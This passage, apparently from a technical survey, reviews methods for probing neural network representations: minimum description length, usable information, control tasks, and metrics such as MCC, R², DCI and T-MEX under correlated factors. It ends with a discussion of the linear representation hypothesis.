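Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn probing into a problem of sending messages. Alice has the codes and the labels, Bob has only the codes, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a type of probe and a way to train it. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one, where a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total, called the online codelength, is

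L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their codes)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose Alice sends 100 labels in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. She needs 10 × 2 + 30 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.4 = 59 bits with the noisy code, 20 + 54 + 30 = 104 with the tangled code, and 200 with no code at all. The message is longer when the probe needs more examples to learn.

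Their alternative, the variational code, puts a price on the probe's weights:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | c_i) ]

Alice and Bob start from an agreed distribution α over the weights θ, and training turns it into β. The first term grows the more precisely training has to fix the weights, and the second is the code length for sending each label y_i with the resulting probe.

Voita and Titov applied both to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet depend on the rest of the sentence.

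| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online codelength, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to send. The probe could memorise them, but only with a lot of training data. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had a shorter codelength in all ten.

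This improves on selectivity because nobody has to find a probe of the right size first. It still depends on how many labels Alice has to send. If the 100 images in the example become 1,000, the ranking reverses, although neither code has changed. The noisy code needs another 900 × 0.4 = 360 bits, for a total of 419, while the tangled code needs only 45 more, for a total of 149.

### Usable information

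Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the reader instead of counting examples. Their usable information is the numerator of the InfoE score described earlier, with cross-entropy as the loss and any chosen family 𝒱 of predictors:

I_𝒱(c → z) = H_𝒱(z | nothing) − H_𝒱(z | c)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. In the example, if the last row of the table shows the best any probe in 𝒱 can do, the noisy code has 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 bits of usable information about shape and the tangled code has 1.95. The amount of training data no longer matters, and only the choice of 𝒱 restricts effort.

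Processing data can increase usable information but not mutual information. In code B from the section on explicitness, the two binary entries are equal for a cube and different for a sphere. If all four combinations are equally likely, a logistic regression can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0. Adding a third entry, c₃ = c₁ × c₂, raises the usable information to 1 bit. The weighted sum c₁ + c₂ − 2c₃ is then 0 for every cube and 1 for every sphere, so a logistic regression can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The mutual information stays at 1 bit because the new entry is computed from the old ones.

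The data-processing inequality still holds, because it concerns an ideal reader who could have done the multiplication without help. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. By Shannon's measure it contains everything about the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing until somebody else does. On this view, an encoder similarly puts information into a form that a linear probe can use.

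Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple families of predictors, the likely error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The guarantee weakens for very flexible families because their predictors can overfit.

Researchers can also calculate usable information for single examples, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the result can be negative. If a predictor gives the correct label, "cube", a probability of 1/4 without the code and 1/8 with it, the usable information for that image is −1 bit. Researchers can use these values to find the images on which a code lowers the probability of the correct label.

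### How much data to reach a target

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, noticed the reversal that affects description length and blamed the lack of a definition of success. They ask the user to name an acceptable loss ε first. The sample complexity is then the smallest training set that achieves it:

n_ε = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

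L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. A companion measure, the surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target along the way:

S_ε = Σ_n max(0, L(n) − ε)

With a target of 0.45 bits, the noisy code in the example needs 40 images and has a surplus of 17 bits, while the tangled code needs 100 images and has a surplus of 59 bits. With a target of 0.1 bits, the tangled code still needs 100 images and its surplus rises to 94 bits, but the noisy code never reaches the target. The choice between the codes depends on the accuracy the user needs, not on the amount of evaluation data.

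The reversal also occurs with real data. Whitney and colleagues classified handwritten digits from raw pixels, from a VAE's code and from the last hidden layer of a network trained on small colour photographs. With 60 labelled digits, the VAE's code gave the lowest loss, 0.70, although none of the three was good enough to be useful. With 31,936 digits, it gave the highest, 0.13, compared with 0.10 for pixels and 0.05 for the photograph network. To reach a loss of 0.1, a probe needed 3,395 digits with the photograph network's features, 31,936 with pixels, and more than that with the VAE's code. Of the measures from this period, the number of labels needed to reach a given loss comes closest to answering the original question. The encoder's contribution is the saving in labels, and a probe on the photograph network's features needs about a ninth as many as a probe on pixels.

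The answer still depends on how the probe learns. Suppose, as a theoretical example, that the label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in a long string are 1. An algorithm that solves linear equations can find the relevant bits from slightly more examples than the string has bits, but a neural network trained in the usual way may need far more. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that future work combine several algorithms.

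### What a restricted probe can still tell

None of these measures refutes the case for using the best probe to estimate how much information the code contains. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may reveal how the information is arranged and whether later stages could easily use it.

How a model arranges information affects how well a linear probe can read it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues tried to read the board from the activations of a small language model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time when they classified discs as black or white, but reached 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

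The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Converting one into the other is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute but a small neural network can. A network that succeeded with "black" and "white" could therefore have done the conversion itself, so its success wouldn't have shown how the model represents the board. The linear probe's failure was informative only once somebody had thought of the better labels. Without them, it would have suggested that the model had no clear record of the board.

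### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) says there is no consensus on how complex a probe should be. The latter reports results for both a linear probe and a small neural network, trained to predict which of four directions a language model will choose while it navigates a grid. At the positions in the model's reasoning that their method selects, the linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 for one model and 0.50 for another, and the network reached 0.86 and 0.62. Linear probes trained at random positions reached 0.66 and 0.35, so selecting the positions improved accuracy more than switching to the network did. Other current probes combine many positions, for example by learning which ones to attend to, which gives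 the probe another task to learn.

Control tasks have become routine, but the name now covers two different tests. In Hewitt and Liang's version, words keep the same random tags in the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs, and many recent controls fit that looser description. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and retrains the probe. Because the test questions are new, a probe of any size could beat 25% only by luck. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, with ten shuffles for each of three trained models. On a task about odd and even counts, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%.

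Controls of this kind can reveal a leak between training and test data, or a label that is easy to guess. They can't measure how well the probe memorises, because memorising wouldn't help. Selectivity of this sort is little more than accuracy above chance, which can be high even when the probe is far too confident in its wrong answers. In *Cosine Misleads*, the answer probes beat their controls by over 25 points at one position for all five models, yet for several of the models the probe's cross-entropy was worse than that of guessing from the frequencies of the four answers.

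The more careful papers include controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when inserted into a run without such reasoning. Early states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The control probes use the same penalty on their weights as the real ones. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must detect something besides position.

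*Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, requires two baselines: a probe trained on random labels, and the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of test items. The second is more demanding, because if one set has longer questions, a probe can beat the first using question length alone.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) doesn't use control tasks. Its linear probes predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and they are tested only on words absent from their training data, so memorising the count for each training word wouldn't help. This is a good reason to omit the control, but it doesn't quite rule out memorisation. Language models split many words into pieces, and if the test words share pieces with the training words, a linear probe might learn a count for each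 piece and add them up.

Results from this year also show that selectivity can be hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracks selectivity during the training of two language models. The control scores hardly change, so for many tasks the selectivity curve is the ordinary score curve shifted down. For two tasks about sentence structure, selectivity rises steadily but stays negative throughout. For the tasks about word sequences, it is higher than the real probe's score, because the control probe can't predict words that weren't in its training data. Replacing selectivity with the ordinary score changes the category of only one of twelve tasks, on balance, in each model.

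There is new evidence that probes can succeed even when the encoder has learned nothing. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a linear classifier reached an accuracy of 0.928 on one task using a language model that had not yet been trained, so the paper does not attribute all of the probe's early success to the model's learning. A larger probe doesn't always add to this problem. In *Refit the Probe*, a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.969 and a linear probe scored 0.961. On models trained with a different kind of supervision, the larger probe scored 0.525 and the linear probe 0.560. The extra capacity gave the larger probe little chance to solve the task by itself.

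Some researchers try to avoid training a probe with labels. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, objects to attaching a language model to an encoder and asking for descriptions, because the language model can write fluently about a scene from its own knowledge. Liu instead groups a video encoder's vectors into a small set of symbols without using labels, then checks whether the symbols differ between kinds of action. They do, but they contain only 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about the action, so this method misses most of what a trained probe might find.

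*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) uses a geometric measure called manifold capacity. Roughly, it measures how few random directions one can keep and still separate two groups of activations with a flat boundary. While a model works through a logical expression, the capacity for each intermediate result rises just before the model writes it down and soon falls back close to the random baseline. A trained linear probe can still read the result with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps. Chun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between information that the model retains and information that is ready for use. Manifold capacity requires no training or tuning, but it includes no test on new examples, so it complements a probe rather than replacing it. The finding suggests that success with a linear probe can overstate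 how prominent a factor is in the code.

### Settling a particular case

Suppose a probe with one hidden layer recovers the cube's angle from a ten-dimensional code with an R² of 0.98 on new images. To see how much of the computation the encoder has done, one can train the same kind of network on the raw pixels and plot the loss against the number of labelled images for both. If the probe needs 500 images with the code and 50,000 with the pixels to reach the same loss, the encoder has done most of the computation. If the curves are close together, the probe is probably learning to do it itself. Repeating the comparison with smaller probes shows whether the code's advantage depends on the choice of network. If a linear probe trained to predict the angle's sine and cosine does nearly as well, the code leaves little for a probe to compute.

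The test images should include combinations missing from the probe's training data, such as red cubes at angles where the training images had only blue ones, so that memorizing individual objects isn't enough. For words, one can hold out whole words from the probe's training data, or compare the model's vectors with vectors that don't depend on the sentence. If there is an obvious shortcut, such as the length of a shadow, a classifier that uses only the shortcut should do clearly worse than the probe. In many cases the encoder and the probe will each do a substantial part of the computation, and the two loss curves then describe the division better than attributing the result to only one of them.

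## When scores mislead: correlated factors, missing factors and large codes

When factors are correlated, a score can mislead even if the probe works as it should. Suppose most of the large objects in a set of images are red. A code that stores only colour then predicts size fairly well, and a researcher may conclude that the encoder has recovered both factors. The standard image benchmarks rarely expose this problem, because their designers vary every factor independently.

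### Early counterexamples

In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) tested whether popular scores are high for every code that separates the factors and low for every code that doesn't. D failed both tests. In one counterexample, eleven dimensions each have an importance of 0.8 for their own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. D is only 0.6 because the ten small importances together add a lot of entropy. In another, one dimension encodes its factor perfectly, while the other encodes very little and mixes two factors. D is 0.957 because the second dimension gets hardly any weight. Of the five scores they examined, only the mutual information gap (MIG) passed both tests.

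Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of the β-VAE on each of two image datasets and compared how different scores ranked them. The rankings often agreed only weakly and sometimes ran in opposite directions, so two people tuning the same model with different scores would have kept different versions. On codes made of pure noise, the lasso versions of D and C exceeded 0.3 because the lasso still leaves a few weights nonzero by chance. They also noted that every score they reviewed assumes independent factors.

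Encoders trained on data with correlated factors are especially likely to mix those factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, many on datasets altered so that two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, vary together. They proved that a model assuming independent code dimensions can match such data perfectly only if its code mixes the correlated factors. Of 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and angle in two of its dimensions.

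### The mean correlation coefficient

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the scores so far. They calculated each code directly from known factor values instead of training an encoder, so poor training can't cause a wrong score. Most of their experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

They also counted the scores used in 62 conference papers on recovering hidden factors, published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still reports the MCC for the recovery of single factors, and R² for groups of factors.

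The MCC gives each factor its own code dimension and averages the strength of the correlations:

MCC = (1/K) max_π Σ_j | corr(z_j, c_π(j)) |

Here K is the number of factors, and π assigns dimensions to factors. Suppose colour has a correlation of 0.9 with dimension 1 and 0.6 with dimension 2, while angle has 0.8 and 0.7. Assigning dimension 1 to colour and dimension 2 to angle gives an average of 0.8, and the opposite assignment gives 0.7, so the MCC is 0.8. The usual (Pearson) correlation measures how close a relation is to a straight line. Some papers use Spearman's version, which compares ranks, so a curved relation that always rises or always falls also gets the maximum score.

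Researchers usually take an MCC near 1 as evidence of identifiability in the strong sense, meaning that the code equals the factors apart from their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues show that whether this interpretation is valid depends on the data as well as the code.

### A circuit with too many factors

Their running example is an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: the surrounding temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. A thermostat could make T and I vary together, although either could still change without the other. The relation between temperature and resistance is stricter, because each temperature allows only one resistance:

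R = R₀ (1 + α(T − T₀))

Ohm's law, V = IR, then determines the voltage, so only two of the four factors can vary freely. An encoder that stores T and I has lost nothing, since the other two factors can be calculated from the two laws. An encoder that stores T and R has lost the current and the voltage. Both encoders keep two of the four factors, but a good score should be higher for the first.

### Correlated factors

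To see what ordinary correlation does to the MCC, Joshi and colleagues mix two factors symmetrically:

c₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and c₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1

If both factors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the correlation between each factor and its own dimension is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε = 0.5, this is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when ρ is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as ρ does. The encoder mixes the factors in the same way each time, so the rise comes only from the change in the data. A strong negative correlation also raises the value, after a dip to 0.87 at ρ = −0.5. In the experiments, the MCC of a mixed code rose as high as 0.97.

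Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that the MCC can't show whether a code separates causally related factors. They overstated the problem by giving a code that mixes such factors an MCC of exactly 1. The formula reaches 1 only in the limit, but the difference hardly matters at high correlations.

D has the opposite weakness. It fell almost to zero for any noticeable mixing, whatever the correlation, so a low D does not show whether a code is useless or can easily be unmixed by a linear probe. R² stayed high for the mixed codes because the probe undoes the mixing.

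R² is less dependable when a factor is missing. Suppose two factors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the code keeps only the first. One can write the second as

z₂ = 0.8 z₁ + e

where e is the part of z₂ that has no correlation with z₁, and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The best linear prediction of z₂ is 0.8 z₁, which leaves an error of e, so R² is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The encoder may have discarded everything specific to the second factor, yet the probe seems to recover nearly two thirds of it.

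The table compares four codes when the factors are independent and when their correlation is 0.8. The code that stores only the sum, in two identical copies, is another example from Joshi and colleagues.

| Code | MCC, independent | MCC, correlated | Average R², independent | Average R², correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors, separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both factors, mixed with ε = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
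| First factor only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Sum of the factors, stored twice | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

When factors are correlated, a code can lose half of the dimensions along which they vary and still get an MCC of 0.95 and an average R² of 0.90. Many papers would report these scores as a success.

The R² of 0.64 correctly measures how well the first factor predicts the second on data with the same correlation, but it is not evidence that the encoder recorded the second factor. A simple check is to train the probe to predict e instead of z₂. The code with only the first factor then gets an R² of 0, and the code with only the sum gets 0.1.

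### Missing factors

Dropping factors lowers R² but leaves the MCC at 1. Joshi and colleagues contradict themselves about D. They state in their opening summary that D is perfect even when nine of ten factors are missing, and they prove in their appendix that D tends to 1 as the sample grows. But when they describe the experiment, they report that D declines steadily as factors are dropped.

The likely cause is how the importances are scaled when D is calculated. The proof assumes that a probe for a missing factor gives every dimension an importance near zero, so that the factor drops out of the average. Eastwood and colleagues, however, scale each factor's importances to add up to 1, as does common software for decision trees. If only one dimension remains, all ten probes then give it an importance of 1, including the nine that predict nothing. The dimension appears equally important for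 all ten factors, so D is 0. The same code can therefore score 1 without the scaling and 0 with it. Papers that report D should state which version they used and report informativeness next to it.

A code can leave out a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it, as current and resistance determine voltage in the circuit. Joshi and colleagues tested such omissions with ten factors. When one factor was the cube of another, a code without the cube kept an R² near 1, as it should. When one factor depended on two others together, no score showed that leaving it out was harmless. R² fell as if information had been lost, and the MCC stayed at 1, but it does so whichever factors are missing.

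For R², this failure may come from the probe. If the factors are normally distributed, a linear probe predicts the cube of a factor with an R² of 0.6, which gives an average of 0.96 over all ten factors. For the product of two independent factors with zero mean, its R² is 0 and the average is 0.90. A probe that could multiply would recover the product. The paper calls its R² probe linear in one place and nonlinear in another, so it is unclear how much a better probe would have helped.

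Exact dependence between factors can also lower the score of a perfect code. If one dimension stores temperature and another stores resistance, a decision tree can predict resistance from either dimension. The tree may divide the importance between them, which lowers D below 1 even though each dimension stores exactly one factor. The drop was smaller with 20 factors than with five, but larger samples did not remove it.

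### More dimensions than factors

Researchers seldom know how many factors a large trained model represents, and its codes usually have far more dimensions than there are factors they can label. Joshi and colleagues imitated this by making the code larger while keeping the same five factors.

When every dimension was a different linear mixture of the factors, D rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although the larger code was no better separated. This is probably because a few of the 50 mixtures of five factors happen to lie close to a single factor, and the probes rely on those. Someone comparing a small encoder with a large one could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in modularity.

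The MCC erred in the other direction on a series of codes in which each factor had its own group of dimensions, such as a sine and a cosine, and no dimension contained information about another factor. The MCC was about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor and 0.65 with ten, because it uses only one dimension from each group. D stayed near 1, so neither score is consistently too high or too low for large codes.

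R² collapsed on codes that stored each factor on a nonlinear scale and added dimensions that combined several factors nonlinearly. The paper is again inconsistent, since one of its overviews lists R² as robust to large codes and another lists it as failing on them. All the main scores stayed the same only for codes with simple rescaled copies of the factors.

### Scores from pure noise

In their last test, the code consisted of random numbers unrelated to the factors, so every score should have been close to 0. The MCC was not, because it searches for the best match. In a sample of n, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is typically around

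√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. With m code dimensions to choose from, each factor will find one that matches it about this well by chance. Joshi and colleagues compared this value with the scores they observed when the code had as many dimensions as there were factors:

| Code dimensions per sample | Predicted chance MCC | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
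| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

They recommend distrusting the MCC whenever there is more than one dimension for every ten samples. But the score predicted by the formula also depends on the number of dimensions. The predicted values in the table are for a code with ten dimensions, so a ratio of 0.5 means 20 samples. With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the predicted score is only 0.08. For one of their own examples, a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples, the formula gives about 0.2, which is enough to distort a comparison but far below 0.95.

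The observed scores are also hard to explain. The paper attributes the gap to the formula's inaccuracy for small codes and samples. But with ten dimensions and 20 samples, the largest chance correlation for a factor averages only about 0.4, and the MCC can't exceed the average of these maxima. The warning about noise is sound, but the figure of 0.83 shouldn't be used as a general estimate of the effect's size.

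Their other recommendation, which avoids the difficulty, is to compute every score for a random code with the same number of dimensions, factors and samples, and report it next to the real code's score. This baseline plays the same role as a control task for a probe.

R² stayed near 0 on noise because it was computed on held-out samples. Computing it on the training samples would have inflated it. A linear probe with 100 random inputs has an expected R² of about 0.5 when it is fitted and scored on the same 200 samples.

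### Why R-squared held up best

R² was the most dependable score in these tests, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. It held up partly because it doesn't measure whether a code separates the factors. A linear probe gives the same R² to a code that separates them and to one that mixes them reversibly. If a paper claims to have separated the factors, replacing the MCC with R² would remove a misleading score, but the paper would still need evidence of separation.

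R² also needs more data than the MCC. When each dimension stored its factor on a curved scale, R² required about 500 samples to become reliable, and with 50 samples it varied more between repetitions than any other score.

### InfoMEC

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* introduced InfoE, described earlier, as one of three scores that together form InfoMEC. The other two, InfoM for modularity and InfoC for compactness, use mutual information, so unlike the MCC they don't penalise a code for storing a factor on a curved scale. For one code dimension, the modularity score is

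InfoM_i = ( s_i − 1/K ) / ( 1 − 1/K )

Here the dimension's information about each factor is divided by that factor's entropy, and s_i is the main factor's share of the sum of these values. A dimension with 0.9 bits about shape and 0.3 bits about colour has an s_i of 0.75 if the two factors have equal entropy, so it scores 0.5. For the same dimension, Ridgeway and Mozer's score was 0.89 and D was 0.19. InfoC makes the corresponding comparison for each factor across the code dimensions.

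*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* corrects several practical faults of older scores. It estimates mutual information for continuous codes from the distances between neighbouring samples instead of from bins, and it removes dimensions that hardly vary because they would distort the average. Its scores for modularity (InfoM) and compactness (InfoC) avoid the slow and delicate tuning of random forests. Over the paper's models and datasets, the rank correlation with the corresponding DCI score was 0.80 for InfoM and 0.59 for InfoC.

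InfoMEC doesn't solve the problem of correlated factors. If two yes-or-no factors agree in nine cases out of ten, their correlation is 0.8. In a code that copies each factor into its own dimension, each dimension has 1 bit of information about its own factor and 0.53 bits about the other, so InfoM is 0.31 even though the code separates them perfectly. MIG, which had passed both tests in 2019, has the same weakness. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 for perfectly separated codes as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

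### Holding the other factors fixed

The fault lies in the requirement that a dimension carry information about only one factor. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, use pictures of fruit as an example. A dimension that stores only shape still reveals something about colour, because a banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow. They therefore ask whether the dimension reveals anything more about colour once the shape is known:

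I(c_i ; the other factors | z_i) = 0

A dimension that depends only on shape meets this condition however strongly shape and colour are correlated, but a dimension that changes with colour among bananas of the same shape does not.

Yao and colleagues built their score, T-MEX, on a similar idea. For each pairing of a dimension with a factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related after accounting for all the other factors. The experimenter specifies in advance which pairs should be related, and T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the test result differs from this specification, so 0 is best. Even a perfect code will sometimes score above 0. If two pairs should be unrelated and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect code scores 0.1 on average, assuming the tests never miss a real relation.

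One test of T-MEX simulated three causally related factors and a code meant to contain only the first. A well-trained encoder predicted the first factor with an R² of 0.998, but it also reached 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. Its average T-MEX was 0.12, close to chance. When the other two factors were deliberately mixed into the code, T-MEX rose to 2, one for each leak. The R² values for those factors fell to 0.54 and 0.66, which would wrongly suggest that the contaminated code was cleaner.

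When the codes were used to correct for a hidden common cause, those with a high T-MEX gave more biased estimates of one variable's effect on another. Similarly, among models that classified the behaviour of ants in videos, those with a T-MEX of 1 gave more biased estimates of a treatment's effect than those with a T-MEX of 0.

T-MEX counts leaks without measuring their size. It can flag a trivial leak when the sample is very large and miss a serious one when the sample is small. The result also depends on the choice of statistical test. T-MEX also can't handle exact dependence like that in the circuit. Once the current and the resistance are fixed, the voltage can't vary, so no test can show whether a dimension responds to voltage in particular. The experimenter would first have to notice the redundancy and remove one of the three factors from the list.

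## What a linear probe shows about how factors are represented

Suppose a linear probe recovers the cube's angle almost perfectly from a code of 768 numbers, even though the factors are independent and the test images are new. Many researchers would conclude that the encoder represents the angle linearly, as a direction in the space of codes. The idea that neural networks generally represent information this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 149 in 2024.

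The score alone doesn't support the conclusion, because a high score shows only that some weighted sum of the 768 numbers gives the angle. The angle could account for much of the variation in the code, or it could be a faint pattern that the probe picked out among many others. Researchers aren't split into two camps on this question. David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory co-wrote both a theorem in favour of linear codes and two of the recent papers that warn against relying on linear probes.

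### Why a classifier might learn a linear code

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a network trained only to sort images into classes can end up with a linear code of the underlying factors. They treat the factors of an image as a point z on a unit sphere in d dimensions. Each class a has a central vector v_a on the same sphere, and the images of that class scatter around it:

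p(z | class a) ∝ exp(κ v_a · z)

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere, and a larger κ means tighter classes. A generator turns each point z into a different image. The network has an encoder with d outputs and a linear layer with a weight vector w_a for each class.

One can see why the result holds by comparing log-odds. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class a against class b are κ(v_a − v_b) · z. The network's log-odds are β(w_a − w_b) · c, where β is a scale factor. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so at the minimum

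β (w_a − w_b) · c = κ (v_a − v_b) · z for every pair of classes

With enough classes pointing in enough directions, these linear equations determine z from c and c from z. The code is therefore an invertible linear map of the factors, even though the network was trained without labels for colour or angle. Such a map can mix the factors thoroughly, so the theorem guarantees explicitness but not modularity.

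The assumptions are demanding, since training has to reach the best possible solution, the code needs as many dimensions as the space of factors, and the factors have to lie on a sphere. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that an object's pose doesn't fit the sphere assumption. In simulations built to match the assumptions, with 100 classes, a linear probe recovered the factors with an R² of 0.998 in five dimensions, 0.972 in ten and 0.821 in twenty. Making the classes much tighter reduced the five-dimensional R² to 0.655. Replacing the von Mises–Fisher distribution with a normal one broke the assumptions but still gave an R² of 0.996.

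They also trained networks to name the type of object in the standard benchmark images, then used linear probes to predict the other factors. On 3D Shapes, the correlation between the predicted and true orientation was 0.04 for a probe on the pixels and 0.93 for a probe on a convolutional network's code. For one position coordinate in the robotic-arm photographs, the correlation was 0.14 with the pixels and 0.83 with the code. These results agree with the theory but don't test it closely, because the codes had 512 dimensions, far more than the theorem allows.

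The last test used ImageNet-X, a set of ordinary photographs that people have annotated for properties such as unusual brightness, size or position. Linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer of two standard image networks predicted most of these properties significantly better than chance. A few, including whether a picture was unusually dark, could also be predicted from raw pixels and from untrained networks. As Lee and colleagues point out, beating chance is weak evidence about how a code is organised. A linear probe with 60% accuracy on a yes-or-no property would beat chance, but a nonlinear probe might reach 95% on the same code.

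They also point out that the leading theorems about language models apply only to the last layer, just before the model computes its word probabilities. In experiments, linear probes usually work best on the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

### Linear readouts inside the network

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the explanation in the architecture of transformers instead of their training. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector. Attention moves information between positions through a linear map, and the final word scores are weighted sums. Suppose one of these maps has to detect "France" both in "I went to Paris" and in "I visited Marseille". If w is the direction it reads, and h₁ and h₂ are the two vectors, then

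w · h₁ = w · h₂, so w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

The two vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so all the information about France that the map can use lies along the same direction, w, in every sentence.

The theorem is a nearly circular explanation of why linear probes work, because it covers only "communicable" features, and Saurez and colleagues include linear decodability in the definition of "communicable". The theorem shows what follows if a linear map reads a feature, but not that the model has to pass on any particular feature this way.

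The experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more informative. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its final linear layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the representations of the numbers formed a circle, as they tend to in ordinary transformers, and the linear probe succeeded too. When a nonlinear network reads the activations, training evidently no longer pushes the model to keep information linearly readable. Real transformers also contain many nonlinear components that read activations, and Saurez and colleagues concede that features acting through nonlinear gating may not follow their rule.

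They also used a model's own vector for a word such as "France" as a probe. This probe wasn't trained, so it can't have learned the task. With LLaMA3-8B, it sorted descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" into five countries with 83% accuracy, and emotional sentences into six emotions with 52% accuracy. But these figures are for the best attention head on each task, so they are higher than a typical head would give.

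Even a perfect linear probe can mislead about the shape of a code. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Linear probes could pick out each of the seven days, as they can with evenly spaced directions of an angle. Someone who saw only the seven scores might imagine seven unrelated directions and miss the circle. Findings like this rule out the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions. The weak version, that some features are, is true but hard to test, because one can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

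### Random features are readable too

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) raise the more basic objection that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Control tasks with random labels don't address this objection because they test how easily the probe memorises, whereas in this case the labels are real, the test images are new and the probe is as simple as possible.

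A representation might encode a factor t, which runs from 0 to 1, as a thousand features of the form cos(wt + b), with w and b chosen at random. None of these waves looks like t, but a linear probe can find weights that combine them into a close approximation of it. This works because a weighted sum of enough different waves can approximate almost any smooth curve, including a straight line.

The proof treats the factor as an average over all possible random features:

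z_j(x) = average over ω of β_j(ω) ψ_ω(x)

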